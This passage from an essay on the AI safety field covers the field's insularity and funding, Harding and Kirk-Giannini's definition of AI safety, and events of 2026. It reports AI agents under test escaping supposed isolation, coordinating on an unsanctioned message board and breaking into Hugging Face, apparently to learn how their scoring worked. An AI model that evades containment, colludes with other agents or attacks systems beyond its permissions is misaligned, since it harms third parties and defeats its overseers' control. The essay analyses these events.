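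The essay's best evidence that this does harm concerns the quality of the work. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability had reinvented existing methods because they paid little attention to mainstream research. Other researchers compared studies of whether AI systems scheme against their users with the ape language experiments of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. These researchers wanted better experiments because they thought the risk of scheming was serious.

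A reader of Transformer added that people who talk mostly to one another never learn to explain themselves to outsiders, and that their public appeals rest on abstract calculations about billions of future lives.

It is fair to call the older core insular, but that description fits the whole field less well every year. Most of the safety papers at the 2026 conferences had no detectable link to the core's organisations or donors. Funding is still concentrated, though. Among the safety papers from 2019 to 2026 whose authors thanked a philanthropic funder, 120 credited Open Philanthropy and ten credited the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most common.

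### What should count as AI safety?

The language model that sorted the conference papers followed instructions to put fairness in a separate category from safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think this boundary is a mistake. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue for what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on biased hiring software and research on machines that might take over the world would then both be AI safety.

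They expect most AI safety researchers to accept this definition if asked, but point out that many don't follow it in practice. Researchers often describe the field's goal in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which tries to stop things like aircraft and power stations from failing. Both habits leave out some harms. For example, a surveillance system can do great harm while working exactly as its designers intended.

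Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, rather than how people use the term now. Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering. The choice matters because the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. They argue that if the Safety Conception is best, researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophes should work together more closely, and both should have a place in political discussions of AI safety.

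They also want people to judge each project on its merits instead of ruling some out by definition. This is sensible, but it would still leave room for very different priorities. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years could accept the Safety Conception and still spend every dollar on preventing that, since by their estimate every other harm is far smaller. Under the definition, they would at least have to defend that estimate to colleagues who study other harms.

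A broad field would also have drawbacks. It would include specialists in labour law, computer security and medical statistics, who may have little to teach one another, and a grant committee would need to compare very different kinds of proposals. But funders already have to choose between preventing discrimination and preventing catastrophe, and calling only one of them "safety" makes that choice harder to see.

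### The old worries and the neglected ones

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August 2026 by the independent evaluator METR, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked.

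Vinge warned in 1993 that a confined machine would not stay confined, and Omohundro argued in 2007 that machines would seek things useful for almost any goal. The agents' behavior is good evidence that the early writers had picked a real problem, but they were less accurate about the details. The agents were language models with no written utility function, and there was no sign of an intelligence explosion. Hundreds of them worked together, whereas Yudkowsky had expected one machine to pull far ahead of everything else.

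The neglected problems have also arrived. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because of reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The study lists AI only as a possible cause. If AI is responsible for even part of the gap, it has begun to affect office work at a stage of development that Yudkowsky expected to pass too quickly to matter.

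Legal documents now address Hughes's question about who should own powerful machines. When the AI company Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune described its structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. A trust elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through another company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders have almost no control.

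Governments want control too. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported the following month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A perfectly obedient model would not end this dispute, because the company and the government disagree about which orders it should obey.
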